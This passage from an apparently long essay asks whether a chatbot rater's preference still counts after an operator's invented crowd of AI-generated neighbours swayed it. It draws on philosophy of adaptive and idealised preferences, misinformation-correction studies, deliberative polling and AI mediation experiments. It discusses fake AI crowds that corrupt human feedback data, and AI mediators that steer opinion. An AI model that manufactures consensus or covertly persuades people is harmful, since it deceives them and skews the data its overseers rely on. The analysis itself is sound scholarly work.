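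The philosopher Donald Bruckner would leave more to the person's judgment. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), he argues that many preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the test is the person's own appraisal. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to love it has no reason to distrust that love. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he adds that people should reflect on how a preference formed as well as on what it is for. The rater can't do this properly yet, because she is wrong about how hers formed.

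### What she endorses now

One test, from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will, is whether people endorse their own desires. Frankfurt imagined an addict who wants a drug but also wants to be rid of the craving. The second want is a second-order desire, a desire about a desire, and it shows that the addict doesn't identify with the craving. If he did, Frankfurt would have treated the craving as the addict's own, however it arose.

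The rater passes this test easily. She favours basic income and likes being someone who cares whether her neighbours can pay the rent. The advantage of the test is that we can take her at her word without looking into her past.

But the threads may have changed what the rater endorses as well as what she wants, since the invented neighbours also admired people who supported basic income. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient wishes. On Frankfurt's test, her wish to be obedient has authority over her wish to refuse, although many people would trust the refusal more. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. He also asks when a person has to endorse a preference for it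 to count. The rater endorses hers today, but she would have rejected it before she read the threads.

### How the preference came about

In 1991, John Christman proposed judging a preference by its history, roughly by asking whether the person would have resisted it if she had watched it forming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman and Alfred Mele both require that she not endorse the preference under conditions that effectively prevent reflection.

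If a former employee of the operator had shown the rater the software behind the threads in the third week, the rater would surely have been angry and might have dropped the idea. But she might also have said she was glad to have started thinking about poverty, even though someone had lied to her. On Christman's test, her preference has authority only if she would have reacted in the second way. Nobody can find that out from her choice between two chatbot answers, and she may not know herself until she learns the truth.

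Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) compares two equally dedicated philosophers. Ann became dedicated through years of her own choices. Beth was easy-going until her dean had brainwashers give her Ann's values. Both now endorse their dedication, so both pass Frankfurt's test. Mele thinks Beth's dedication isn't autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to shape her own values.

The rater read the comments, weighed them and rejected some, so nothing bypassed her judgement in this way. But she was reasoning about a town that didn't exist, which makes her closer to another of Mele's characters, a king who reasons well but whose staff give him false reports about his country. His decisions follow from his own values, yet his staff largely control what he does.

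Colburn offers a test that fits the fake crowd more closely. He calls an influence covert if it can explain a preference only while it stays hidden. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. They would wrongly put this down to how good ice cream is. The rater would explain her support for basic income by saying that two hundred local people had thought about it and come round to it. In fact, one operator wanted her to believe this, and the deception would not have worked if she had known about it. Colburn's later paper, *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), argues that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. On this view, a basic income might still help the rater pay her rent, but getting the policy she favoured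 would not in itself make her life go better.

Bruckner replies that a covert origin does not show that anything is wrong with a preference. He says Colburn overlooks the difference between what first produced a preference and what sustains it now, and confuses causes with justifications. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Nobody rejects the structure for that reason, because later evidence supports it. Similarly, the rater may have started to favour basic income because of the crowd and favour it now because of a trial she has read about. Bruckner's reply supports counting her preference only if something like the trial now sustains it instead of the crowd.

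Another approach is to test whether injustice shaped the preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that preferences can lack autonomy because unjust conditions shaped them. The operator's deception could count as an injustice to the rater. But unconnected AI accounts that happened to run on the same model could have posted much the same comments without anyone intending to mislead her. She would be just as misinformed, though perhaps nobody would have treated her unjustly. If her preference is equally doubtful in both cases, her false picture of the town matters more than the injustice.

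### Reasons and false headcounts

Some philosophers and economists judge a preference by the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List gave this idea a mathematical form in *Where do preferences come from?* (2013). In their model, a person considers some properties of the options and ignores the rest. If M is the set of properties that matter to her, she likes x at least as much as y exactly when:

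{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Here ≥ is a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. Her preferences can change when M changes, even though the ranking stays the same.

Suppose the rater at first opposes a basic income because she considers only its cost. If the threads lead her to also consider poverty, she may rank an option that is costly and reduces poverty above one that does neither. If basic income does reduce poverty, she is now responding to a real feature of the policy, and the fake crowd merely drew her attention to it. But the threads may instead have led her to consider that "most people here want it". If that is false, correcting her mistake would restore her old preference without changing her values.

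Dietrich and List explain how reasons produce preferences but do not say which reasons are good. Their model still separates what the rater cares about from what she believes about the options, and the crowd could have changed either.

Synthetic consensus gives people false beliefs about how many others agree and how independently those others made up their minds. Suppose two hundred real residents support basic income because they all read the same columnist. A rater who favors the policy because she thinks the town should get what it wants has made no mistake, since two hundred people do want it. A rater who takes their agreement as evidence that the policy works is mistaken, because she is relying on the judgment of one columnist. If the residents are fake, both raters are mistaken.

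The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each commenter has a 60 per cent chance of being right about it. One commenter's support makes the odds 1.5 to 1 in its favour. Support from ten independent commenters makes them about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰). If one operator wrote all ten comments and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

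### The objection that all preferences are social

A critic could say that AI-manufactured social proof is not a special case, since every preference has a social history. The critic might add that fashion and advertising work in the same way, and that no company asks its raters why they like a particular style of clothing.

Unlike manufactured social proof, fashion usually doesn't mislead people about how many others have made the same choice. Someone who buys wide trousers because her friends wear them is right about how many of them do, and she knows they copy one another. Open advertising is also different, because viewers know who is trying to persuade them, though they may not know how. Crisp's example is a fictional cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertisements appeal to an unconscious desire for adventure. The appeal would sound ridiculous if the company made it openly. Colburn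 thinks such covert techniques are common.

Some human practices are even closer to a fake crowd. Theatres in nineteenth-century Paris paid people to sit in the audience and applaud, and sellers now pay for fake reviews. The critic is right that consistency requires treating these practices the same way as AI-manufactured social proof. But that makes the preferences they produce doubtful too. It doesn't make the rater's preferences more reliable.

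An argument from origins alone would discredit too many values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that challenge people's values on the grounds that evolution produced them. If any origin unconnected with the truth were enough to discredit a value, parents would have to distrust their love for their children. The objection to the rater's preference is only that she holds it for a reason she would give up if she knew the facts.

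*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) argues that when a government steers people towards ends they had not chosen, the main wrong is that an actor with great power over their lives has shaped those ends, as with party propaganda in schools. The problem is not that people failed to form their ends alone, since nobody does. An operator with two hundred convincing fake neighbours in every town would have some of that power. A company could therefore accept each rater's preference as her own and still object to one operator deciding what its chatbot says.

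### When the crowd was right

Suppose a careful poll now finds that most of the town really does support basic income, and a trial shows that it works. The rater's beliefs were true only by luck, like those of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock, because the operator would have written the same comments if the town had been hostile and the trial had failed. The facts support her preference, but they can't be her reason for it until she learns about the poll and the trial.

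Pettigrew considers a related worry about nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented, without removing any options. A nudge might give people the ends they would have set for themselves, but for different reasons, so that the ends seem inauthentic. He expects liberals to disagree about whether this matters. It probably matters less to the company than to the rater, because her answer trains the reward model in the same way whatever her reasons.

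### When she keeps it after learning the truth

In another version of the case, the rater learns about the operator and still favours basic income. Colburn, following Crisp, thinks the explanation of her preference must then change. Either she can give other reasons for it, or she disowns it and it becomes something like an unwanted craving. But she may do neither, and simply find that basic income still seems right to her.

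A preference can survive without any good reason. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. The experimenters then told them the scores were invented. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs. The difference largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained that false impressions tend to persist.

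If a rater keeps her preference after hearing the truth, that is therefore weaker evidence in its favour than it seems. It would help to ask her for a reason that doesn't depend on the crowd, and to ask whether that reason would have persuaded her if a single stranger had given it. Even then, she may have changed the meaning of her reason to suit her new preference, an error that *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes. She might say that basic income is fair, as she would have said of any policy she liked. But by "fair" she may once have meant that people keep what they earn, and now mean that everyone receives the same amount.

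### When she has built a life on it

Now suppose the operator confesses only after ten years. By then the rater has left her job to campaign for basic income, married another campaigner and made most of her friends through the cause. Her preference now rests on things the crowd never supplied, such as promises, people who rely on her and years of her own reading, so it would be odd to tell her that none of this is really hers.

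Her attachment still doesn't justify what the operator did. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who is deciding when to have a child. She carries a virus that will give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, but she can avoid this risk by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad that she had that child and not another. But this future gladness is a bad reason not to wait. Likewise, the rater may have good reason to continue with the life she has built, although nobody had good reason to trick her into it.

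The ten years count for less if she always campaigned on the claim that the town spontaneously came to support basic income, because much of what she did then depended on the original false belief. The time matters because it gave her chances to test her view and find other reasons for it, which she may or may not have taken.

### The earlier self and the later self

Before she read the threads, the rater would have disapproved of the campaigner she became, who now thinks her earlier self was ignorant. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a similar conflict in the life of a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist. He will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks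 her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she could plausibly see herself as bound by her promise to the young man, and believe that the older man can't release her from it.

The rater left no such instructions, but a company could ask for them in advance. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's preferences about how their preferences form. Many raters would probably say that they don't want a fake crowd to change their minds. That answer would not always decide whether an influenced preference should count, because Franklin and colleagues also think that a weak preference of this kind should not automatically override a strong preference about something else.

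Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This works well when someone already wants to save for retirement and only needs a reminder. But Sunstein (2017) acknowledges in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the standard is ambiguous when the nudge itself produces the later preference, since people may be content with whichever outcome they get.

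Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar conclusion about transformative experiences, such as falling in love, which change a person's core preferences as well as what she knows. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, report that several critics see preferences that depend on the nudge as a serious obstacle to nudging. Pettigrew gives the example of a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. The new parent comes to love the child, learns what the government did and is glad of it. If only the later self's judgment counts, anyone can justify changing a person by changing her so much that she approves afterwards.

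Pettigrew's own solution is for a person to decide by a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves value each outcome. He represents these values as numbers, called utilities. In one example, someone values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. If they give three quarters of the weight to their present self and one quarter to their future self, parenthood scores 38 (¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128). The child-free life scores 12, because their values would not change if they stayed child-free. On this proposal, a nudge is legitimate only if the weighted averages favour it both before and after it takes place.

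The rater's case shows what this involves. Suppose that, before the threads, she valued having a basic income at 6 and not having one at 10. Afterwards, and even knowing about the operator, she values them at 16 and 4. If w is the share of the weight that goes to her earlier self, the averages are:

Basic income: 6w + 16(1 − w) = 16 − 10w

No basic income: 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w

If the rater's earlier self gives itself 80 per cent of the weight, having no basic income scores higher, by 8.8 to 8. If her later self gives itself 80 per cent (w = 0.2), basic income scores higher, by 14 to 5.2. The operator's campaign therefore fails Pettigrew's test. But the rater has to act on her current weights, which favour basic income. On the same theory, she can be right to act on the resulting preference even though the operator acted illegitimately.

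Worryingly, the calculation also allows a manipulator to make a campaign legitimate by making people care more intensely about its aim. If the threads had made her value basic income at 32 instead of 16, it would have won by 11.2 to 8.8 even on her earlier self's weights, and the campaign would have passed. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. He could make a similar exception for selves that a deceiver has produced, but he would then have to ask how the preference came about, as Christman does.

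Nora Ammann also looks at how a person's values changed. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. One of her characters goes to jazz concerts because he suspects he is missing something, and gradually comes to love the music. Another loves jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her. Ammann is less sure about someone who comes to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept showing them videos about it.

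The rater's case is also unclear by this standard. She chose to read the threads and could have stopped on any day, but the operator hid the one fact that would have made her want to stop. Ammann's concern about preventing legitimate change also limits how a company can respond. If it treated what the rater said before the campaign as her permanent view, it would ignore any good reasons she had found since.

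### Where the accounts agree and divide

The accounts give different verdicts depending on what the rater would do if she learned the truth.

| What the account requires | She would give the preference up | She would keep it for reasons of her own | She would keep it but can't say why |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it concedes nothing everyone is entitled to (Nussbaum) | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| That she endorses it now (Frankfurt) | Counts for now | Counts | Counts if she endorses it |
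| That she would not have resisted its forming (Christman) | Probably doesn't count | Counts if she accepts how it began | Counts if she accepts how it began |
| That it has no covert explanation (Colburn) | Doesn't count | Counts once those reasons explain it | Unclear |
| That it responds to good reasons | Doesn't count | Counts if the reasons are good | Doesn't count |

The accounts mostly agree that a preference can count if the rater now holds it for good reasons of her own, even if a fake crowd started it. Those that look at a preference's history or the reasons for it also mostly agree that the preference lacks authority if she would give it up on learning that the crowd was fake. Frankfurt's test differs because it depends on what she endorses today, and Nussbaum's differs because her list does not exclude preferences such as support for basic income.

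They differ most over the rater who would keep her preference but can't say why. Most people can't explain many of their tastes, such as why they like a particular song, and it would be strange to ignore their choice of music for that reason. If the operator had invented a fashion for cheerful chatbots and the rater had come to enjoy them, there might be nothing left for her to be wrong about. Basic income is different, because people who favour a policy usually think it will do some good, and they can be wrong about that.

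## Replacing actual preferences with idealised ones

A company could train a chatbot on what a rater would want under better conditions, instead of on what she says she wants. Philosophers and economists used such idealised preferences long before reward models existed, mostly to explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi describes a man who asks for medicine B, although only medicine A works against his type of pneumonia. He wants to get well, so in a clear sense he would prefer A.

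The rater also based her choice on a false belief. But it is harder to say what she would prefer without that belief, because the threads may have affected much more than her estimate of how many neighbours support basic income.

### Four versions of the ideal

Richard Brandt's version comes closest to something a company could try. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the facts that bear on a desire. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt ruled out rewards, loaded language and any appeal to someone's prestige, so that only facts and logic could influence the desire. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survived this process and irrational if it faded.

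The rater would think repeatedly about the fact that one operator was behind the two hundred names. The company would count her support for basic income only if it survived this. But a desire can survive because it is too deeply ingrained for facts to affect it. Brandt accepted this and called such desires rational too. Sennett objects that this would make an alcoholic's craving rational as long as no facts could shift it. It would also favour a thorough operator, since the more firmly the threads had fixed the rater's preference, the more likely it would be to pass. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. If the rater keeps her preference but can't say why, it might belong there.

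In an earlier paper, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi distinguished the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He excluded antisocial preferences such as envy and malice, even when they were true preferences. Otherwise, he insisted that a person's own preferences remain the final standard, so nobody could replace the rater's view of basic income just because they thought it was foolish.

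Harsanyi later also excluded "spurious" preferences. For example, people may pretend to have a preference because it seems fashionable, and eventually convince themselves they have it. That would cover a rater who at first only pretended to agree with the threads and then came to believe she did. But he didn't want to remove all social influence, and thought people usually benefit from following others' example and advice.

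In Peter Railton's version, the fully informed self acts as an adviser, and the question is what it would want the actual self to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why. A labourer with little schooling might enjoy proving theorems if he became fully informed, but this wouldn't make difficult mathematics good for him as he is now. Similarly, an informed version of the rater might enjoy a forty-page answer on tax policy but recommend a one-page answer for the actual rater.

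The adviser needs a standard for deciding what suits her. Shemmer points out that Railton can't just make the adviser benevolent, because benevolence means caring about her well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. A company that asked an AI model to play the adviser would have the same problem and need to decide what the adviser should aim for.

These three theories idealise one person at a time. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealising the wishes of humanity as a whole and making the result the initial goal of a future superintelligence. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther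 together". The system would act where the resulting wishes agree. It would weigh the strength of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

Knowing more would correct the rater's false headcount, much as it corrects Fred's guess. But growing up together brings social influence back in. Yudkowsky did this on purpose, because he didn't want to extrapolate what people would become if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell. He added that CEV might exclude some of the ways ideas spread from the extrapolation. Fake crowds would be an obvious candidate, but that choice would depend on the extrapolated wishes of people, some of whom fake crowds have already influenced.

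CEV is a plan for a machine that can model human minds in great detail. Yudkowsky thought people helping each other should be much more cautious and not extrapolate beyond what a friend would readily agree with. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By that rule, a company should not override a rater who knows about the operator and stands by her answer.

### Three different corrections

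For someone who has read the fake threads, better conditions can mean several things. The company could ask what she would prefer if she had never read them. It could tell her that the crowd was fake and ask again. Or it could give her all the relevant information and time to consider it.

Each of these can give a different result. Suppose the rater chooses among three chatbot answers: one concluding that basic income would help the economy, one that it would hurt, and a balanced one. She picks the favourable answer if she puts the chance that it would help above 60 per cent, the unfavourable one if she puts it below 40 per cent, and the balanced one otherwise. Before the threads, she put the chance at 50 per cent. The threads showed her two hundred apparent supporters, but also led her to a real trial whose results are three times as likely if basic income helps as if it doesn't. The operator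 left out other trials, whose combined results are six times as likely if it doesn't help.

| What the company does | What she relies on | Odds that it helps | Chance that it helps | Answer she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the threads from her history | Her original view | 1 to 1 | 50% | Balanced |
| Tells her the crowd was fake | Her original view and one trial | 3 to 1 | 75% | Favourable |
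| Gives her full information and time | Her original view and all the trials | 1 to 2 | 33% | Unfavourable |

Removing the threads takes away everything she got from them, including a true finding. A company tries to remove them when it uses people who never saw the crowd to estimate what exposed people would have said without it. The company also has to assume how she would otherwise have spent those six weeks, since she might have read a persuasive columnist instead.

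Telling her the truth removes the false headcount, but the operator still chose the evidence she sees. If she realises that the operator picked the trial because it was favourable, she might treat its results as only 1.2 times as likely if basic income helps as if it doesn't. Her estimate would then be 55 per cent, and she would choose the balanced answer.

Full information also corrects for the missing trials, but it gives her an opinion she has never held. Brandt, Harsanyi, Railton and Yudkowsky all describe something like this. Full information makes sense if the company wants a chatbot that gives people what would serve them best. If the company mainly wants to stop the operator from having any effect, removing the threads makes more sense, even though it sometimes discards what people have learned.

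### Whether a fully informed self is possible

Full information would have to include what it is like to live with each option. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls an objection he raised in 1994 using the example of first kisses. Someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another one as a person who has never been kissed. Shemmer summarises a related argument by the philosopher Connie Rosati, that comparing different lives would require someone to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, even though taking up one excludes the others.

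Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate on the forum LessWrong, describes two kinds of adviser that Sobel considered. One lives each possible life in turn and remembers the earlier ones, which affects how the later ones feel. The other forgets each life before starting the next, but may reach judgments that contradict one another. The fake threads raise a similar problem, because an adviser who knows that the night-shift nurse was invented can't read her comments as the rater did.

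These objections are much weaker if the adviser doesn't have to be perfect. Gwern argues that the objections assume an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard that almost no method of making moral decisions could meet. The rater doesn't need to sample every possible life to learn that one operator wrote the comments. The objections are a bigger problem for CEV and Railton's adviser than for a company that wants to correct a few false beliefs.

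Rosati also questioned why the rater should care what her informed self wants. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) reports the argument that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Full information might change the rater so much that she would no longer recognise her informed self as herself. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that people's motives already include ideals about who they want to be. If the rater wants to be someone who changes her mind for good reasons, she has a reason to listen to a version of herself who has done so.

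But the adviser may also change in ways that the information didn't require. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, where the conversion is consistent with the facts but doesn't follow from them. Similarly, two informed versions of the rater might read every trial of basic income and end up campaigning on opposite sides. Shemmer proposes that the adviser should give only advice that could, in principle, be justified to the actual person or to someone she has reason to trust. He thinks this solves some of the problems with Railton's theory, but that the result no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

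### Why idealise at all

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic objection, which Sobel sets out in order to answer. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch were right whatever it showed, a flat battery could never make it wrong. Similarly, if the rater's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear how better information could make them more accurate. If something else determines what is good for her, we should aim for that directly.

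Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. They don't need to know which flavour should win, because they are only making sure that she tastes each one properly. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

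Even if Sobel is right, his argument justifies correcting only some of the crowd's influence. If the threads convinced the rater that basic income would lower her rent, and it wouldn't, she wants a policy that doesn't exist. But the number of neighbours who support the policy is not one of its effects, so if she understands those effects and likes them, she already wants the policy as it is, even if a fake crowd first got her interested.

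### The order in which information arrives

A perfect reasoner who received all the trials would reach the same conclusion in any order, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then dividing by 6 gives the same result as dividing first. But people often stop reading once they feel sure. If the rater stops when her estimate passes 70 per cent or falls below 30 per cent, seeing the favourable trial first takes her to 75 per cent, and she never sees the others. If the unfavourable trials come first, she falls to 14 per cent and never sees the favourable one.

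Making her read everything would solve that problem, but the order can also affect what she cares about. If she begins with the diaries of people who received a basic income, she may think the policy is worth its cost. If she begins with a town's budget, she may see the same diaries as a few touching stories. Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty and expected different possible future versions of Fred to reach different conclusions. He called the unpredictability of what an idealised person would want "spread", and thought a system should keep options open when spread is large.

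The choice of procedure adds more variation. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several candidates, such as vivid acquaintance with the facts, removing biases, and negotiation or voting among representatives of different perspectives. A company could give groups of raters the same material in different random orders. If 80 per cent choose the balanced answer whatever the order, the result is fairly robust. If the majority answer depends on what raters read first, the result reflects the reading order more than an idealised preference.

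### Whether there is a pure preference underneath

Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification, and his list of flaws to remove includes conformity. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach assumes a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a person's psychology, whose preferences would appear if the psychology stopped interfering.

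They cite an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is right. They also imagine Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. They give him perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, and call him SuperReasoner. If his reasons don't settle whether cake or fruit is better, he can still take whichever is in front without making an error, and he has no hidden preference between them.

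Even a careful thinker may have several ways to resolve an inconsistency. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two pairs of gambles:

1. $500,000 for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
2. An 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million.

He preferred the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then asked himself whether he would take $500,000 for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain money, and reversed his choice in the second pair to match. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think that the new question revealed the uniquely correct answer. A different question might have led him to reverse his first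 choice instead.

The rater might similarly have no preference between two well-written answers until the crowd gave her one. Removing the crowd's influence would leave her undecided, and a company that made her choose anyway would be creating the preference it claimed to recover. The company would do better to let her record a tie.

This criticism doesn't rule out correcting plain errors. Infante and colleagues accept that households usually make a mistake when they pay more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. The rater's false headcount is a similar mistake, since the two hundred neighbours don't exist whatever she thinks about basic income. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends a form of purification that needs no inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together. This could justify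 asking the rater to make her views consistent, although Savage's example suggests there may be several ways to do so.

### Telling people and asking again

The easiest practical approximation is to tell raters about the operator and ask them again. How well this works depends on whether people give up a belief when they learn that its basis was false. People often don't seem to give it up completely, judging by the students who kept their opinion of their own ability after learning that their scores were invented.

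Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross found something similar in 1980. Students read invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. After learning that the cases were fictitious, the students still tended to believe in the link, especially if they had written an explanation of it. A rater who has spent weeks explaining to friends why basic income works may also have developed reasons that no longer depend on the crowd.

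Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in 2020 and found that misinformation still had a slight influence, on average, after it was corrected. Attitudes may be harder to correct than beliefs. In her 2016 paper "Belief Echoes", Emily Thorson showed people a damaging claim about a political candidate and then immediately refuted it. They accepted the correction but still liked the candidate less than people who had never seen the claim, an effect she called a "belief echo". A rater could likewise accept that the crowd was fake and still feel warmly about basic income.

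More detailed corrections can have lasting effects. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person had given. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This suggests that raters may need answers to the particular arguments that persuaded them, as well as a notice that the crowd was fake.

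A company that tried disclosure would also need a comparison group, because people change their answers when asked twice even without it. Suppose 55 per cent of raters in each group choose the favourable answer at first. When asked again, 49 per cent of those told about the operator choose it, compared with 53 per cent of those told nothing new. The disclosure then accounts for 4 points of the 6-point drop. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4 points if the company compared only the second answers, so the difference could still be due to chance. Comparing how each person's answer changed would give a more precise estimate.

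Disclosure can also push people too far. Someone who feels foolish may reject basic income out of anger at the operator, or may comply again, this time with the company, by giving the different answer they guess it expects. Raters who never saw the threads might start to doubt real majorities. The company can check for this by also telling some unexposed people and seeing whether their answers change.

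### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good chance to consider it. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials and discusses the issue in small groups with trained moderators. The groups also question experts who disagree with each other, and then everyone answers the questionnaire again in private.

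America in One Room, one of the best-known examples, brought more than 500 registered US voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five issues. Fishkin and colleagues also surveyed a control group that did not attend. Many of the most partisan positions lost support among the participants. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live legally in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted.

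So deliberation can change opinions a great deal, but that doesn't show that the new opinions are the ones an ideal reasoner would reach. Participants learn what the others think while they learn facts and arguments. Brandt excluded prestige from his therapy, but nobody can stop participants from deferring to a retired economist at their table. Private questionnaires reduce the pressure to comply but don't stop people from taking the group's agreement as evidence.

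The make-up of the groups matters. In 2005, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike, even when members gave them anonymously afterwards. But these groups were politically one-sided and had none of the briefing materials or moderators that Fishkin uses. When Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, they found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform.

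A fake crowd could still influence people who had never read its comments. If 10 per cent of participants had been exposed and the organisers randomly assigned people to groups of 12, about 72 per cent of the groups would include at least one exposed person. That person could sincerely report that nearly everyone in her town now supports basic income, and the others would have little reason to doubt her. Organisers could reduce this risk by describing known campaigns in the briefing materials, but this wouldn't help with campaigns that nobody has discovered.

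Deliberation is also slow. Covering five issues took a long weekend, so a company could use it only for a few important topics, preferably those on which raters are closely divided and a fake crowd has the most influence.

### Deliberation with AI

AI can make deliberation much cheaper. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups in several steps:

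1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best ones.
4. The participants rate these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group chooses again.

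The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Many moved towards a shared position afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

A preference of 56 per cent is fairly modest, and it measures how much people liked the statements, which may differ from how well informed the statements were. People may have converged because they found good reasons in the statement, or because it told them what the group agreed on. The second would be social proof, although from a real group. The model that predicts people's rankings also learned from human ratings, so it is a kind of reward model. If a fake crowd had influenced those ratings, the system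 meant to help people overcome that influence could reproduce it.

Later work has used similar methods outside the laboratory. Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) combined language models with online dialogues among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The process produced joint statements with at least 84 per cent agreement on each side. The participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work with people who don't want common ground.

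An AI mediator can also steer people without their noticing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that chooses an AI mediator because people who use it reach agreement might end up with one that is good at persuading them.

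A company could check for this by randomly assigning groups to mediators from different developers, giving every group the same briefing materials and comparing the results. If the groups using one mediator consistently favour basic income more, the mediator is part of the reason. Similar results across mediators would be less conclusive, because different developers' models learn from much of the same text and could all lean the same way.

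## Filtering out or discounting influenced responses

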